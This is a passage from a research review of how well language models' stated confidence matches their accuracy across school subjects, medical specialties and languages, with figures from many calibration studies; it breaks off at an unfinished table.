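School subjects provide the numbers that the programming study lacks. Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, tested three models from 2024 on physics, chemistry and biology at three levels. The high-school and college questions came from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. The expert questions came from GPQA, whose authors hold or are studying for a PhD. When the researchers simply asked for an answer and a confidence, the results were as follows, with accuracy before the slash and expected calibration error (ECE) after it:

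| Questions | Llama-3-70B | Claude 3 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-school physics | 60.0% / 28.4 | 48.7% / 40.9 | 72.0% / 20.6 |
| High-school chemistry | 67.0% / 20.7 | 59.5% / 30.9 | 79.0% / 12.5 |
| High-school biology | 90.0% / 2.1 | 89.7% / 2.3 | 94.8% / 2.9 |
| College physics | 53.0% / 32.8 | 52.0% / 37.0 | 67.0% / 25.3 |
| College chemistry | 56.0% / 29.9 | 54.0% / 35.9 | 59.0% / 31.1 |
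| College biology | 90.0% / 1.4 | 87.1% / 4.2 | 95.7% / 4.0 |
| Expert physics | 35.0% / 47.0 | 28.9% / 55.6 | 43.3% / 43.4 |
| Expert chemistry | 30.6% / 50.7 | 32.2% / 51.8 | 35.0% / 48.5 |
| Expert biology | 54.3% / 29.9 | 47.1% / 39.9 | 68.6% / 20.1 |

Every model was most accurate and best calibrated in biology at every level. Expected calibration error (ECE) doesn't show whether a model was overconfident or underconfident, but it does limit what its mean confidence can have been. Mean confidence can be at most accuracy plus ECE, and it equals that sum if the model is overconfident at every confidence level. One would expect roughly that pattern in physics and chemistry, where the sums range only from 81% to 93% while accuracy ranges from 29% to 79%. The models seem to have stated much the same confidence throughout, so they were best calibrated in the subject where they got the most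 answers right.

Biology loses its advantage when the questions are hard enough. Llama answered 54.3% of expert biology questions and 56.0% of college chemistry questions correctly, and its ECE was 29.9 points on both. Claude's results for expert biology and high-school physics were almost as close. Xu and colleagues did not estimate coverage, and there's no obvious reason to think models have seen much less physics than biology. The physics questions may simply require more calculation. Difficulty can also change the gap within a subject. In the life-expectancy test by Michael and colleagues, overconfidence grew as the margin allowed around the true age at death narrowed.

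Changing how researchers ask for confidence can reverse the ranking of subjects by calibration. Xu and colleagues also had the models read ten questions and estimate how many they could get right without answering them, then compared the estimates with the models' separate answers to the same questions. On college questions, Claude's ECE fell from 37.0 to 2.0 points in physics and from 35.9 to 9.0 in chemistry, but rose from 4.2 to 17.1 in biology. Claude's accuracy in biology was 89.3%, and confidence can't exceed 100%, so overconfidence could account for at most 10.7 of those 17.1 points. Claude was underconfident on at least some of the biology questions. Biology also became Llama's worst-calibrated college subject, but remained GPT-4o's best.

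The psychology experiments suggested that a calibration error this large was possible in a subject where the model performs well. However, the error is mostly underconfidence, whereas the hypothesis predicts overconfidence.

Some subjects are sparsely covered because mainly speakers of one language write about them. *Evaluating Large Language Model with Knowledge Oriented Language Specific Simple Question Answering* (2025) found significantly higher expected calibration error (ECE) on language-specific knowledge than on general knowledge. Calibration was again better on the better-covered material, though the language of the question can also affect the result.

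### Medical specialties

Medical exams sort their questions by specialty, so researchers can compare common and less common fields within one profession. The review *Large language models in healthcare* notes that only a minority of studies report calibration, and that in those studies models are often overconfident in wrong outputs, particularly in low-resource specialties. This would mean that models are more confident in their errors where coverage is thin, which is stronger evidence against the hypothesis than a larger gap between confidence and accuracy would be. But this is a general statement about a mixed literature, and individual comparisons are less clear.

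*Mind the Gap* (2025) measured accuracy and calibration across specialties using semantic entropy, which is how much the meaning of a model's answers varies when it is asked the same question repeatedly. In pediatrics, DeepSeek-R1-70B was the most accurate model, at about 89%, but it was worse calibrated than Llama-3.1-70B, which was about 85% accurate. The study suggests that greater accuracy can come with overconfidence.

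This is weak evidence that greater knowledge makes a model overconfident. It compares two models in one specialty, and the difference in calibration was only borderline significant (p = 0.05). The researchers measured calibration with the Brier score, the average squared difference between an answer's confidence and its outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). Like ECE, the Brier score penalises underconfidence as well as overconfidence. DeepSeek-R1-70B also had the best average calibration scores in about half of the specialties, so it did not have this problem generally.

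Agreement between answers can also indicate confidence. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) examined medical exam questions on which models had reached a unanimous answer. That answer was wrong for six of the 42 cardiology questions (14.3%) and five of the 29 hematology questions (17.2%). This comparison comes close to testing whether equally confident answers are equally reliable in different subjects, but the samples are so small that one more cardiology error would nearly eliminate the difference.

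Larger samples have the same problem to a lesser degree. *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* used 100 questions for each of 20 specialties. At that sample size, an accuracy of 80% has a margin of error of about 8 points either way, so only large differences between two specialties would stand out. The paper also did not assess the questions' difficulty, so a gap between specialties could come from either the subject or the particular questions used.

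### Models trained for one subject

Researchers can vary a model's exposure to a subject by training it further on that subject, while keeping the questions the same. The programming study did this with eight languages, including Python, C++, Prolog and Ada. It compared models trained on one language, models trained on all eight and models without the extra training. The rank correlation between accuracy and "overestimation" was 0.775 without the extra training, 0.831 after training on all eight languages and 0.921 after training on one. The study concludes that specialisation strengthens the Dunning-Kruger effect.

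But these correlations are based on stated minus pairwise confidence, and the baseline is the one that repeats the figures for 37 languages. Even a correct correlation would measure how regularly two quantities rise together and would reveal little about the size of the overconfidence. A model could be overconfident by 2 points in one language and 4 in another and still show a perfect correlation. To test the hypothesis, the researchers would need to compare a model's confidence and accuracy on Prolog before and after training on it, but the study reports neither.

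Results from medical models are mixed. *Confidence Calibration for Multimodal LLMs* (2026) tested models on questions about medical images. The medically trained LLaVA-1.5-med-7B had an average ECE of 44.28 points, compared with 27.68 for the general model Molmo-7B. LLaVA's AUROC was 49.48%, so its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. The study suggests that fine-tuning on a specialist subject may impair calibration. However, the two models come from different families, so medical training isn't the only difference between them.

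*Fact or Guesswork?* (2025) found the reverse on questions that require judging a single medical fact. It plotted accuracy against confidence for general models from four families and two medical models, MEDITRON-7B and MELLAMA-13B. The medical models were closer to perfect calibration, although MEDITRON was still overconfident when its confidence was between 40% and 80%. This comparison also mixes models of different sizes and origins. Neither study isolates the effect of training on more medical text, and their results may differ because they tested different models.

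### Knowing when not to answer

A model that can decline a question shows its confidence by choosing to answer. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) used this to test 36 models on 6,000 questions across 42 topics in six domains: business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. The models were told that admitting ignorance was better than giving a wrong answer. Another model graded each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. The hallucination rate is the share of incorrect answers among all responses that were not correct. Because it leaves out correct answers, it is closer to confidence on errors than to the overconfidence gap. The benchmark's main score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones.

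More accurate models were not reliably more likely to abstain instead of giving a wrong answer. GPT-5 and Grok 4 had the highest accuracy at launch, 39% each, but their hallucination rates were 81% and 64%. GPT-5 therefore got about 49% of all questions wrong, and Grok 4 about 39%. Claude 4.1 Opus had the best main score, 4.8, and got 36% of questions right and about 31% wrong. Claude 4.5 Haiku had much lower accuracy, 16%, but its hallucination rate was only 26%.

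Newer models answer far more questions correctly, but they still differ widely in how often they guess. Artificial Analysis (2026), the benchmarking firm that runs the test, reported in September that Claude Fable 5.1 had higher accuracy than Claude Fable 5 (67.2% against 65.4%) but also a higher hallucination rate (72.6% against 63.6%). The two changes cancelled out, so both models had the same main score.

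The October 2026 version has 3,000 questions. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the firm removed questions that had become too easy and added new ones, so scores are not comparable with those from the original. Gemini 4 Carbon leads the standings on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* with 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, but its scores imply that it gets about 22% of questions wrong and has a hallucination rate of about 70%. Gemini 4 Carbon has a hallucination rate of 11%, and its scores imply that it gets about 59% of questions right and only 5% wrong. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%.

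These figures compare models. Comparing subjects would require each model's unnormalised results in each domain, but Artificial Analysis publishes domain scores only after normalising them, with the best model in a domain at one end of the scale and the worst at the other. Suppose law scores run from −60 to 10 and health scores from −10 to 60. A model with −20 in law and 30 in health would be 57% of the way up both scales, even though it gives more wrong answers than right ones in law and more right than wrong in health. Normalised scores can show that Claude 4.1 Opus led in law at launch and Grok 4 in health, but not whether models in general are better calibrated in law or in health. The newer version's scores for individual programming languages have the same limitation, so they can't confirm or refute the reported difference between COBOL and Python.

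The main score would be ambiguous even without the normalising. A score of −20 could come from a model that gets 40% right and 60% wrong, or from a much more cautious one that gets 5% right and 25% wrong and leaves 70% unattempted. Jackson and colleagues released 600 of the original questions, which anyone could use to calculate hallucination rates by domain, but they warn that the set is too small to give reliable results for individual domains.

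Raw hallucination rates for all 6,000 questions would still not settle the matter, because the researchers tested candidate questions on leading models to make sure the final set was hard enough. If models can answer most ordinary questions about business but few about a specialised branch of engineering, this filter removes more of the business questions. The remaining business questions cover unusually obscure facts in a familiar subject. They could help test whether a familiar subject makes models guess more readily, but they don't represent what a model knows about business as a whole.

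## Do models look worse on unfamiliar subjects only because the questions are harder?

In most comparisons of subjects, models were more overconfident where they got fewer answers right. A rare programming language such as COBOL has less training text than Python, but questions about it are also harder for models to answer correctly, so their greater overconfidence could be a result of difficulty. In that case, sparse training data would increase overconfidence only by lowering accuracy, as any other source of difficulty does.

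### How difficulty alone can widen the gap

The hard-easy effect requires only that confidence follows accuracy imperfectly. Suppose a model's confidence changes half as much as its accuracy from one subject to another:

| Coverage of the subject | Accuracy | Confidence | Overconfidence gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 95% | 90% | −5 points |
| High | 75% | 80% | +5 points |
| Low | 55% | 70% | +15 points |
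| Very low | 35% | 60% | +25 points |

In all four rows, the same rule sets confidence at 42.5% plus half of accuracy, so every 20-point fall in accuracy lowers confidence by 10 points and adds 10 points to the gap. The rule does not depend on coverage. If the model answered unusually hard questions about the best-covered subject and got 55% of them right, its gap there would also be 15 points.

Confidence can move less than accuracy even when the reasoning behind it is sound. Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, describe a person who has just taken a quiz and doesn't know her score. Beforehand she expected a score of m. Afterwards she has a feeling, y, about how well she did, which is right on average but subject to error. Her best estimate combines the two:

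estimate = w × m + (1 − w) × y

The weight w lies between 0 and 1, and is larger when the feeling is less reliable. A surprisingly good feeling is probably too good, so she is right to discount it. But compared with her real scores, her estimates are on average too low on easy quizzes and too high on hard ones. The formula produces the table if the model's expected score is 85% and the expectation and the feeling have equal weight. The model's confidence is then midway between 85% and 95% in the easiest subject, and midway between 85% and 35% in the hardest.

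This model is overconfident by 10 points overall because its expectation of 85% is higher than its average accuracy of 65%. With an expectation of 65%, the gaps would be −15, −5, +5 and +15 points, which average zero, but the gap in the worst-covered subject would still be 30 points above the gap in the best-covered one. In *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994) pointed to random error in people's judgements as a source of both overconfidence and underconfidence.

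The effect can also arise because the tester knows how hard each question is and the person or model being tested doesn't. *Relation between Belief and Performance in Perceptual Decision Making* considers a task in which people judge the direction of moving dots. The experimenter sorts the results by the difficulty of each trial, which the participants can't see directly. *Bayesian inference with incomplete knowledge explains perceptual confidence* shows that even a mathematical model that reasons correctly from what it sees will be overconfident on hard trials and underconfident on easy ones. A language model may be in a similar position if it can't tell how obscure a fact is.

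Some of the hard-easy effect may come from how it is measured. Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, point out that on questions with two options, confidence runs from 50% to 100%, so a person who gets everything right can only be underconfident or exactly calibrated. Chance variation in measured accuracy can also produce the effect. Suppose four groups of questions all have a true accuracy of 75% and a mean confidence of 75%, but two groups score 80% by luck and two score 70%. The low-scoring groups will look overconfident by 5 points and the others underconfident by 5, although confidence matches true accuracy in all four. When Juslin and colleagues controlled for these two problems in studies of people's general knowledge, the hard-easy effect almost disappeared.

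This kind of luck should even out when researchers repeat the test with new questions, but the larger gap will reappear if models' confidence really changes too little when their accuracy changes.

### Eleven models on six tests

The study by Michael and colleagues, which found the average confidence of 88% and accuracy of 79%, covered six sets of questions. The researchers registered their planned analyses in advance. Averaging their results over the eleven models gives the following figures for each set:

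| Test | Task | Accuracy | Confidence | Overconfidence gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | Science trivia | 96% | 91% | −5 points |
| SAT-EN | Questions about a reading passage | 94% | 82% | −12 points |
| BoolQ | True-or-false trivia | 82% | 92% | +10 points |
| LSAT-AR | Logic puzzles | 59% | 84% | +25 points |
| LifeEval | Predicting age at death | 53% | 61% | +7 points |
| HaluEval | Judging a supplied answer | 52% | 69% | +17 points |

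The researchers supplied the answers on HaluEval, about half of them deliberately false, so the 52% is the share of supplied answers that were true and does not measure the models' ability.

The science trivia bears most directly on familiarity, because its answers were probably in the models' training data, as Michael and colleagues note. Ten of the eleven models were underconfident on it. The exception, Llama-3.1-8B, was the smallest model and was overconfident on all six tests. *Mitigating Overconfidence in Large Language Models* also found that small models were overconfident at every level of difficulty. The larger models' underconfidence counts against the idea that familiar material makes models overconfident overall. But the trivia test could reveal little overconfidence, because at 96% accuracy even a model that was certain of every answer would be overconfident by only 4 points.

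The gap between confidence and accuracy can grow even when confidence barely changes. On the two trivia tests, the models were about as confident on BoolQ as on SciQ (92% against 91%), but their accuracy was 14 percentage points lower on BoolQ. The tests also differ in format, with two possible answers per question on BoolQ and four on SciQ.

All eleven models answered the same logic puzzles, but their accuracy varied. Four models got at least 95% right, and their gaps between confidence and accuracy ranged from −15 to +4 points. The other seven got between 29% and 45% right, with gaps of 26 to 55 points. GPT-4o, for example, had a confidence of 86% and an accuracy of 36%. Differences in training data could contribute to this pattern, but a difference between subjects can't explain it, since the subject was the same for every model.

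Difficulty doesn't explain everything in the table, though. The models were slightly less accurate on LifeEval than on the logic puzzles, yet their gap was 18 points smaller. The kind of task evidently matters too, so it is risky to attribute the difference between any two tests to difficulty alone.

### Changing the difficulty within one subject

LifeEval avoids this problem by varying whether a guess must fall within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of a person's true age at death. US life tables give the actual probability that a guess falls within the margin. A wider margin makes the question easier, but the subject and wording hardly change.

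With a margin of one year, the models' average confidence was 34.2% and the true probability was 9.6%, so they were overconfident by about 25 points. With a margin of 20 years, their confidence was 80.5% and the true probability was 92.0%, so they were underconfident by about 12 points. The true probability rose by 82.4 points and confidence rose by 46.3. Confidence therefore rose 56% as far, close to the "half as far" in the worked example.

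Two of the explanations from research on people don't fit this result well. The margin is part of the question, so the difficulty is not hidden from the model. The life tables give exact probabilities, so luck in a small sample of right and wrong answers can't make the hard questions look worse. The models adjusted their confidence too little for the difficulty.

Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, adjusted their stated confidence much better than the others, which Michael and colleagues call chat models. Accuracy doesn't account for this, since the two groups had almost the same average score, 54.2% and 52.8%. The correlation between stated confidence and the true probability averaged 0.94 for the reasoning models and 0.48 for the chat models. Their expected calibration errors (ECE) were 3.7 and 15.0 points, respectively.

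Michael and colleagues measured the hard-easy effect by how much overconfidence grew as questions got harder. For every 10 points of added difficulty, overconfidence grew by 7.3 points in the chat models and 1.7 in the reasoning models. It grew by 10.0 points in Claude Haiku 3, as it would if the model's confidence were the same on every question, and by only 0.5 in DeepSeek-R1. Difficulty alone would therefore make Claude Haiku 3 look much more overconfident on subjects where it got fewer answers right, but would cause little difference between subjects in a model as insensitive to difficulty as DeepSeek-R1.

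Some reasoning models may have remembered the life tables. Michael and colleagues used a model as a judge, and it found clear use of specific values from the tables in about 71% of the answers from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and in half of those from o3. But memory doesn't explain the whole advantage. Claude Sonnet 3.7 showed such use in only one of 751 answers, yet its overconfidence grew by just 1.8 points for every 10 points of difficulty. The hard-easy effect also remained when the researchers kept only answers with no sign of the tables.

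LifeEval shows that difficulty can produce large gaps within a single subject, but it doesn't vary the subject's coverage, so it can't show whether coverage has a further effect. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) comes closer to comparing subjects. It tested Llama-3.1-70B on questions from six domains, all in the form "Name one X that satisfies Y". The model was nearly always right about rivers and languages, and much less often about regions and awards. Its confidence was also higher in the domains where it was more accurate, so it did respond to differences in difficulty between subjects. According to the paper, however, pooling the domains would hide poor calibration in the harder ones.

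How much a model's confidence changes with difficulty also depends on how researchers ask for it. Xu and colleagues gave GPT-4o 100 factual questions from Natural Questions and 100 from the much harder SimpleQA. When it answered and stated its confidence together, its accuracy fell from 74% on Natural Questions to 31% on SimpleQA, but its confidence rose from 77% to 87%. When it first estimated how many questions it could answer, without answering them, its confidence was 75% on Natural Questions and 25% on SimpleQA, and it then got 36% of the SimpleQA questions right. The reported expected calibration error of 6 points is too small for that 11-point gap, so one of the figures must be wrong. Even so, GPT-4o seems to have had information about the questions' difficulty that wasn't reflected in the confidence it stated alongside its answers.

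### Worse calibration on "easier" questions

Chhikara (2025), in *Mind the Confidence Gap*, tested nine models on three sets of factual questions and reported that large models trained with human feedback can become worse calibrated on "easier queries". These queries are the questions in one set, TriviaQA, and "worse" compares how well calibrated the models were when they answered freely and when they chose from a list that included wrong answers. The finding doesn't support the hypothesis because it doesn't compare familiar subjects with unfamiliar ones.

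Adding the list of answer choices raised GPT-4o's ECE on TriviaQA from 7.1 to 8.3 points and GPT-4 Turbo's from 2.5 to 4.8, even though the questions, and therefore their training data coverage, stayed the same. Chhikara's free-answer results show the usual pattern across question sets, with GPT-4o's ECE at 7.1 points on TriviaQA and 45.0 on SimpleQA.

At least 3.85 of the 8.3 points of error must come from underconfidence. With the list, GPT-4o got 95.55% of the TriviaQA questions right, so even if it had been completely certain of every answer, its confidence would have exceeded its accuracy by only 4.45 points. The study shows that the format of a question can affect calibration even when a model nearly always answers correctly, but it has little bearing on familiarity.

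### Misleading details in problems that look easy

An experiment with economics problems gives the hypothesis somewhat more support. In *Wrong and More Confident*, Akimitsu (2026) gave 38 models 60 unpublished graduate microeconomics problems. Each problem came with and without a red herring, an irrelevant passage that left the correct answer unchanged. The models answered each version five times with a request to explain the answer and five times without. The red herring lowered accuracy by 12.3 percentage points.

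In separate conversations, the models rated the difficulty of each problem from 1 to 10 without solving it. Akimitsu then divided the problems into four groups according to each model's own ratings of the versions without a red herring:

| Model's rating | Accuracy without red herring | Accuracy with red herring | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0–4.0 (easiest) | 66.6% | 49.0% | 17.6 points |
| 4.2–6.5 | 67.7% | 53.4% | 14.3 points |
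| 6.6–7.5 | 59.4% | 49.1% | 10.2 points |
| 7.6–9.5 (hardest) | 38.1% | 32.0% | 6.1 points |

The red herring reduced accuracy most on the problems that models had rated easiest. Part of the reason is that a model can't lose accuracy on a problem it never solves. Such cases made up 42.3% of the hardest-rated group and 14.2% of the easiest-rated group. When Akimitsu left out the problems that a model rarely solved, the loss still shrank as rated difficulty rose, but the trend was weaker and no longer statistically significant. The losses are also closer as a share of the original accuracy, at about a quarter in the easiest group and a sixth in the hardest.

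Even without the red herring, models' difficulty ratings were only weakly correlated with their accuracy (−0.185), and models did no better on the problems they rated easiest than on the next group. With the red herring, they got 49% right both in the easiest group and in the group rated 6.6 to 7.5. If a model were more confident about problems it rated easier, it would therefore be more overconfident about them than about problems it rated harder but answered with the same accuracy.

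Akimitsu didn't ask the models for the probability that an answer was right, however, so it remains unclear whether their confidence follows their difficulty ratings. The title says "more confident" because the models rated the versions with a red herring as 0.18 points easier, a difference that was only marginally significant (p = 0.071). Reasoning models also lost about as much accuracy as the others. They adjusted better to difficulty in LifeEval, where they could see the margin of error, but that ability may not help when they overlook what makes a question hard.

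The experiment also doesn't measure coverage. All the problems come from one field, and none was publicly available. A problem might look easy because it resembles many textbook exercises in the training data, and a model might then follow the usual solution too readily. This would resemble an expert's misplaced confidence, but a problem could also look easy because it is short or simply worded. To tell these causes apart, researchers would need to count similar exercises in the training data and ask the models for their confidence in each answer.

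### Questions of equal difficulty

To separate coverage from difficulty, researchers need to compare subjects with different coverage using questions that the model answers equally accurately. If accuracy is 55% in both groups, any difference in overconfidence comes from a difference in mean confidence. Suppose the model's mean confidence is 75% on obscure facts about famous singers and 65% on basic facts about little-known ones. Familiarity with the subject has then added 10 points of overconfidence. If mean confidence is instead 70% in both groups, difficulty is enough to explain why the model looks worse on unfamiliar subjects.

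Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, show why it matters to control for accuracy when comparing models' calibration. Differences in accuracy between models had a correlation of −0.670 with differences in ECE. When they controlled for accuracy, the model that had looked better calibrated often came out worse, in some settings in more than half of the comparisons.

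One of their methods keeps all the answers but gives them different weights. To compare a model with accuracy a at a lower accuracy b, it uses

weight of a right answer = b / a

weight of a wrong answer = (1 − b) / (1 − a)

Reweighting answers to equalize accuracy across two subjects is easy, but it could falsely suggest that a model is more overconfident about the familiar one. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives 90% confidence to every answer in a familiar subject and gets 90% right, and gives 40% confidence to every answer in an unfamiliar subject and gets 40% right. To bring accuracy in the familiar subject down to 40%, the method counts each wrong answer six times and each right answer 0.44 times. The model's mean confidence there is still 90%, so it now appears overconfident by 50 percentage points. The weights increase the proportion of errors without changing the model's confidence,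 which harder questions might have lowered.

Researchers therefore need questions that are equally hard for the model. They could sort questions into narrow types, such as the release dates of famous films and the directors of obscure ones, and measure the model's accuracy on half the questions of each type. They would then pair types with similar accuracy and compare the model's confidence on the other half. They need new questions for this comparison because the model will have scored low on some types by chance. Its accuracy on those types would tend to rise in the second half, and the researchers could check whether the pairs still matched.

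Researchers should also choose questions the same way in both subjects. Juslin and colleagues found that people's overconfidence differed between questions chosen by researchers and questions representative of a whole class, even after accounting for difficulty. For example, it would be unfair to compare trick questions about famous films with ordinary questions about obscure ones.

If accuracy were 55% and confidence varied little within each group, the test would need about 1,550 questions per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference in the gap at the usual significance level. Repeating the comparison at several levels of accuracy would show whether coverage matters more on hard questions than on easy ones.

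It would also help to compare a model's confidence in its wrong answers on familiar and unfamiliar subjects. Han and Dunning's experts were at least as sure of their mistakes as nonexperts, but they also made fewer. If the model were equally accurate on both kinds of subject but more confident in its errors about familiar ones, that extra confidence could not be a by-product of getting more questions right. The cause might be that the model is more confident in all its answers about familiar subjects, or that it is worse at telling its right answers from its wrong ones there. Comparing its confidence in right answers too would distinguish between these causes.

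## What happens when the same questions are asked in languages with less training data?

When researchers compare a model's answers about two subjects, the questions differ as well as the training coverage. Asking the same questions in two languages avoids much of this problem. If a model answers a chemistry question in English and then in Tamil, the facts and answer options stay the same, but the model has seen less text in Tamil. This rules out the explanation that one set of questions asks about more obscure facts. Accuracy can still fall in Tamil, however, so the comparison doesn't show whether coverage affects overconfidence separately from difficulty.

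### Twenty-five models in fourteen languages

Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, tested 25 decision models, which are language models fine-tuned to return a probability for each of several options instead of writing text. Companies use such models to route requests or block harmful ones, and their software acts directly on the probabilities. The researchers matched 1,880 English questions with versions in 13 other languages, which made 25,626 parallel items in all. They took the probability of the chosen option as the model's confidence, and compared each language with English:

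growth in the overconfidence gap = change in confidence − change in accuracy

The result is zero if confidence falls as far as accuracy, and positive if it falls less.

Every model was less accurate in every other language than in English. On average, accuracy fell by 3.5 points and confidence by 1.8. The overconfidence gap grew in 301 of the 325 combinations of model and language. In English, confidence had exceeded accuracy by only 0.4 points. The table gives the averages for eight of the languages, each figure rounded separately:

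| Language | Change in accuracy | Change in confidence | Growth in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tamil | −7.8 | −5.0 | +2.7 |
| Swahili | −7.3 | −3.9 | +3.5 |
| Thai | −5.0 | −2.4 | +2.7 |
| Hindi | −4.8 | −2.9 | +2.0 |
| Arabic | −4.1 | −1.8 | +2.3 |
| Chinese | −2.2 | −1.0 | +1.2 |
| German | −1.7 | −0.9 | +0.8 |
| Malay | −1.6 | −1.3 | +0.3 |

The models were therefore most overconfident, relative to English, in languages with little training text, the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts. Malay is an exception. It has far less text online than German, yet the models did slightly better in it, perhaps because it closely resembles Indonesian.

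The change in overconfidence also depended on the kind of task. On reasoning questions, accuracy and confidence both fell by 1.4 points, so the gap between them hardly changed. The gap widened on knowledge questions, where accuracy fell by 6.5 points and confidence by 3.3, and on content safety questions, where accuracy fell by 4.3 points and confidence by 1.3. It grew most for safety questions in Swahili (11.6 points) and knowledge questions in Tamil (8.4). Models identified the topic of a text almost equally well in every language, but their accuracy at judging whether one sentence follows from another fell by 9.8 points.

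### Does sparse coverage add anything beyond lower accuracy?

Confidence fell about half as far as accuracy, much as it did in the life-expectancy test, where the subject and language stayed the same. The larger gaps between confidence and accuracy in Tamil and Swahili might therefore be another example of the hard-easy effect.

Confidence responded to falling accuracy at least as much in the languages with the least text as in the others, which suggests that sparse coverage has no further effect of its own. Confidence fell 64% as far as accuracy in Tamil and 53% as far in Swahili, compared with 53% in German and 50% in French. The gap between confidence and accuracy grew more in Tamil because accuracy fell further there.

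The same pattern appears across base models. Most of the 25 models derive from Google's Gemma 4 or Alibaba's Qwen3.8. In Tamil, the eight Qwen3.8 models lost an average of 15.4 points of accuracy and the Gemma models 4.0. The gap between confidence and accuracy grew by 5.3 and 1.5 points, which implies that confidence fell a little under two-thirds as far as accuracy in both groups. Overall, Du and colleagues attribute 60% of the variation in accuracy losses to the language and 34% to the base model. For growth in the gap, the shares are 42% and 20%. Differences between models built on the same base account for another 22%, but for only 3% of the variation in accuracy losses, so developers' fine-tuning choices seem to affect confidence more than they affect how much accuracy a model loses in other languages.

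The most direct evidence comes from languages in which the models were equally accurate. On 100 human-translated questions about whether one sentence follows from another, the models averaged 80.0% accuracy in both Swahili and Russian. They were overconfident by 2.9 points in Swahili and 4.8 in Russian, which has far more training text. With only 100 questions, the difference could easily be due to chance, but it is not evidence that sparse coverage increases overconfidence when accuracy is equal.

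Accuracy also depended on who translated the questions. Du and colleagues took questions that people had translated from English and had a language model translate the same originals. The 25 models did better on the machine's version in all 23 combinations of test and language, and the difference was statistically significant in 12. In a reading test in Tamil, average accuracy rose from 83.5% to 92.6%, and overconfidence fell from 3.9 points to 0.6. The models had been trained on the same amount of Tamil in both cases. The machine's wording was presumably closer to the English and easier for the models, which was enough to remove most of the overconfidence.

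This also means that researchers who test models on machine-translated questions will tend to underestimate the gap. In the main comparison, a language model translated about a fifth of the translated items, and accuracy on those fell by only 0.6 points, compared with 4.1 points on human translations.

### Confidence thresholds set in English

Many applications accept a model's answer only if its confidence reaches a threshold, and pass the rest to a person or a larger model. For each model, Du and colleagues found the lowest threshold at which 95% of the accepted English answers were right, and 85% of the English answers met it. They then applied the same threshold to the other languages, where accuracy among accepted answers averaged 92.6%. In Tamil it was 90.0%, which is twice the intended error rate of 5%, even though fewer answers (80%) met the threshold.

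Setting a separate confidence threshold for each language solves part of the problem. Accuracy among accepted answers averaged 93.7% when each threshold was set using 50 labelled answers, and 94.9% with 500. But only 73% of answers passed the stricter thresholds on average, and 60% in Tamil. The models were less accurate in Tamil, and their confidence was also worse at separating right answers from wrong ones (AUROC was 0.853, compared with 0.895 on the English versions of the questions).

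Developers can also adjust the probabilities themselves. Temperature scaling divides the model's score for each option, z, by a number T before converting the scores into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(zₖ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

A value of T above 1 brings the probabilities closer together, which lowers confidence, and a value below 1 does the reverse. The options keep their order, so accuracy stays the same. Choosing T for each language from 500 labelled answers lowered expected calibration error (ECE) outside English from 4.1 to 2.9 points. A value chosen from English answers overcorrected, changing an average overconfidence of 2.7 points to an underconfidence of 2.1 points. For the two models based on Qwen3.5, even a separate value for each language made calibration worse.

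In the same data, the comparison between English and other languages depends heavily on how researchers calculate ECE. Before any scaling, ECE over all English answers together was 5.2 points, higher than the 4.1-point average for the other languages. Calculating ECE for each type of task and then averaging, which keeps errors on different tasks from canceling out, gave 7.2 points for English and 9.5 for Tamil. These figures also include questions that were not translations of each other, so they compare the languages less cleanly than the parallel items do.

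A single confidence ranking can also treat languages unequally. Hossen, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?*, had small models answer questions in English, Bangla, Hindi and Urdu, and sent the questions with the least confident answers to a larger model. When they ranked answers from all four languages together, the share of questions sent to the larger model differed between languages by up to 30 percentage points. Giving each language the same quota removed the difference with little loss of overall accuracy.

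### Training on more of the language

Du and colleagues also ran 81 fine-tuning experiments, varying the languages and tasks in the training examples. Before fine-tuning, Qwen3.8 was already 21.4 points less accurate in Tamil than in English, compared with 3.9 points for Gemma 4. The difference between the models therefore arose in pretraining. After fine-tuning on 24,000 English examples, Qwen3.8 still had a gap of 19.6 points. Replacing 2,000 of those examples with Tamil ones reduced the gap to 13.9 points, and replacing 8,000 reduced it to 11.9. Gemma 4, whose gap was small from the start, did not measurably benefit from the Tamil examples.

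Training on more languages had no clear effect on how far confidence lagged. Averaged over the 13 languages, Qwen3.8's gap grew by 0.9 points after training on English alone and by 1.0 after training on all the languages, a difference well within the variation between runs.

Before fine-tuning, Gemma 4's confidence was almost identical in every language, so the gap between its confidence and its accuracy was about 3 points wider outside English, matching the drop in accuracy. After fine-tuning on all the languages, accuracy was still 2.6 points lower outside English, but the gap was only 1.1 points wider because confidence was lower there too. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) reports the opposite effect from instruction tuning on high-resource languages, which raised confidence in low-resource ones with little or no gain in accuracy.

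### High-resource and low-resource languages

General models, not just decision models, tend to be better calibrated in English. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) tested models on the same 1,000 multiple-choice questions in seven languages and measured their confidence by token probabilities, repeated answers, stated numbers and wording. The models were best calibrated in English by every method.

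A larger study makes it possible to compare other languages by how much text they have. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Final Layer*, gave models a professionally translated version of MMLU in 15 languages. Their average for high-resource languages includes English, which can hide what happens elsewhere. Separating it gives these ECEs, in points:

| Model | English | Eight other high-resource languages | Six low-resource languages |
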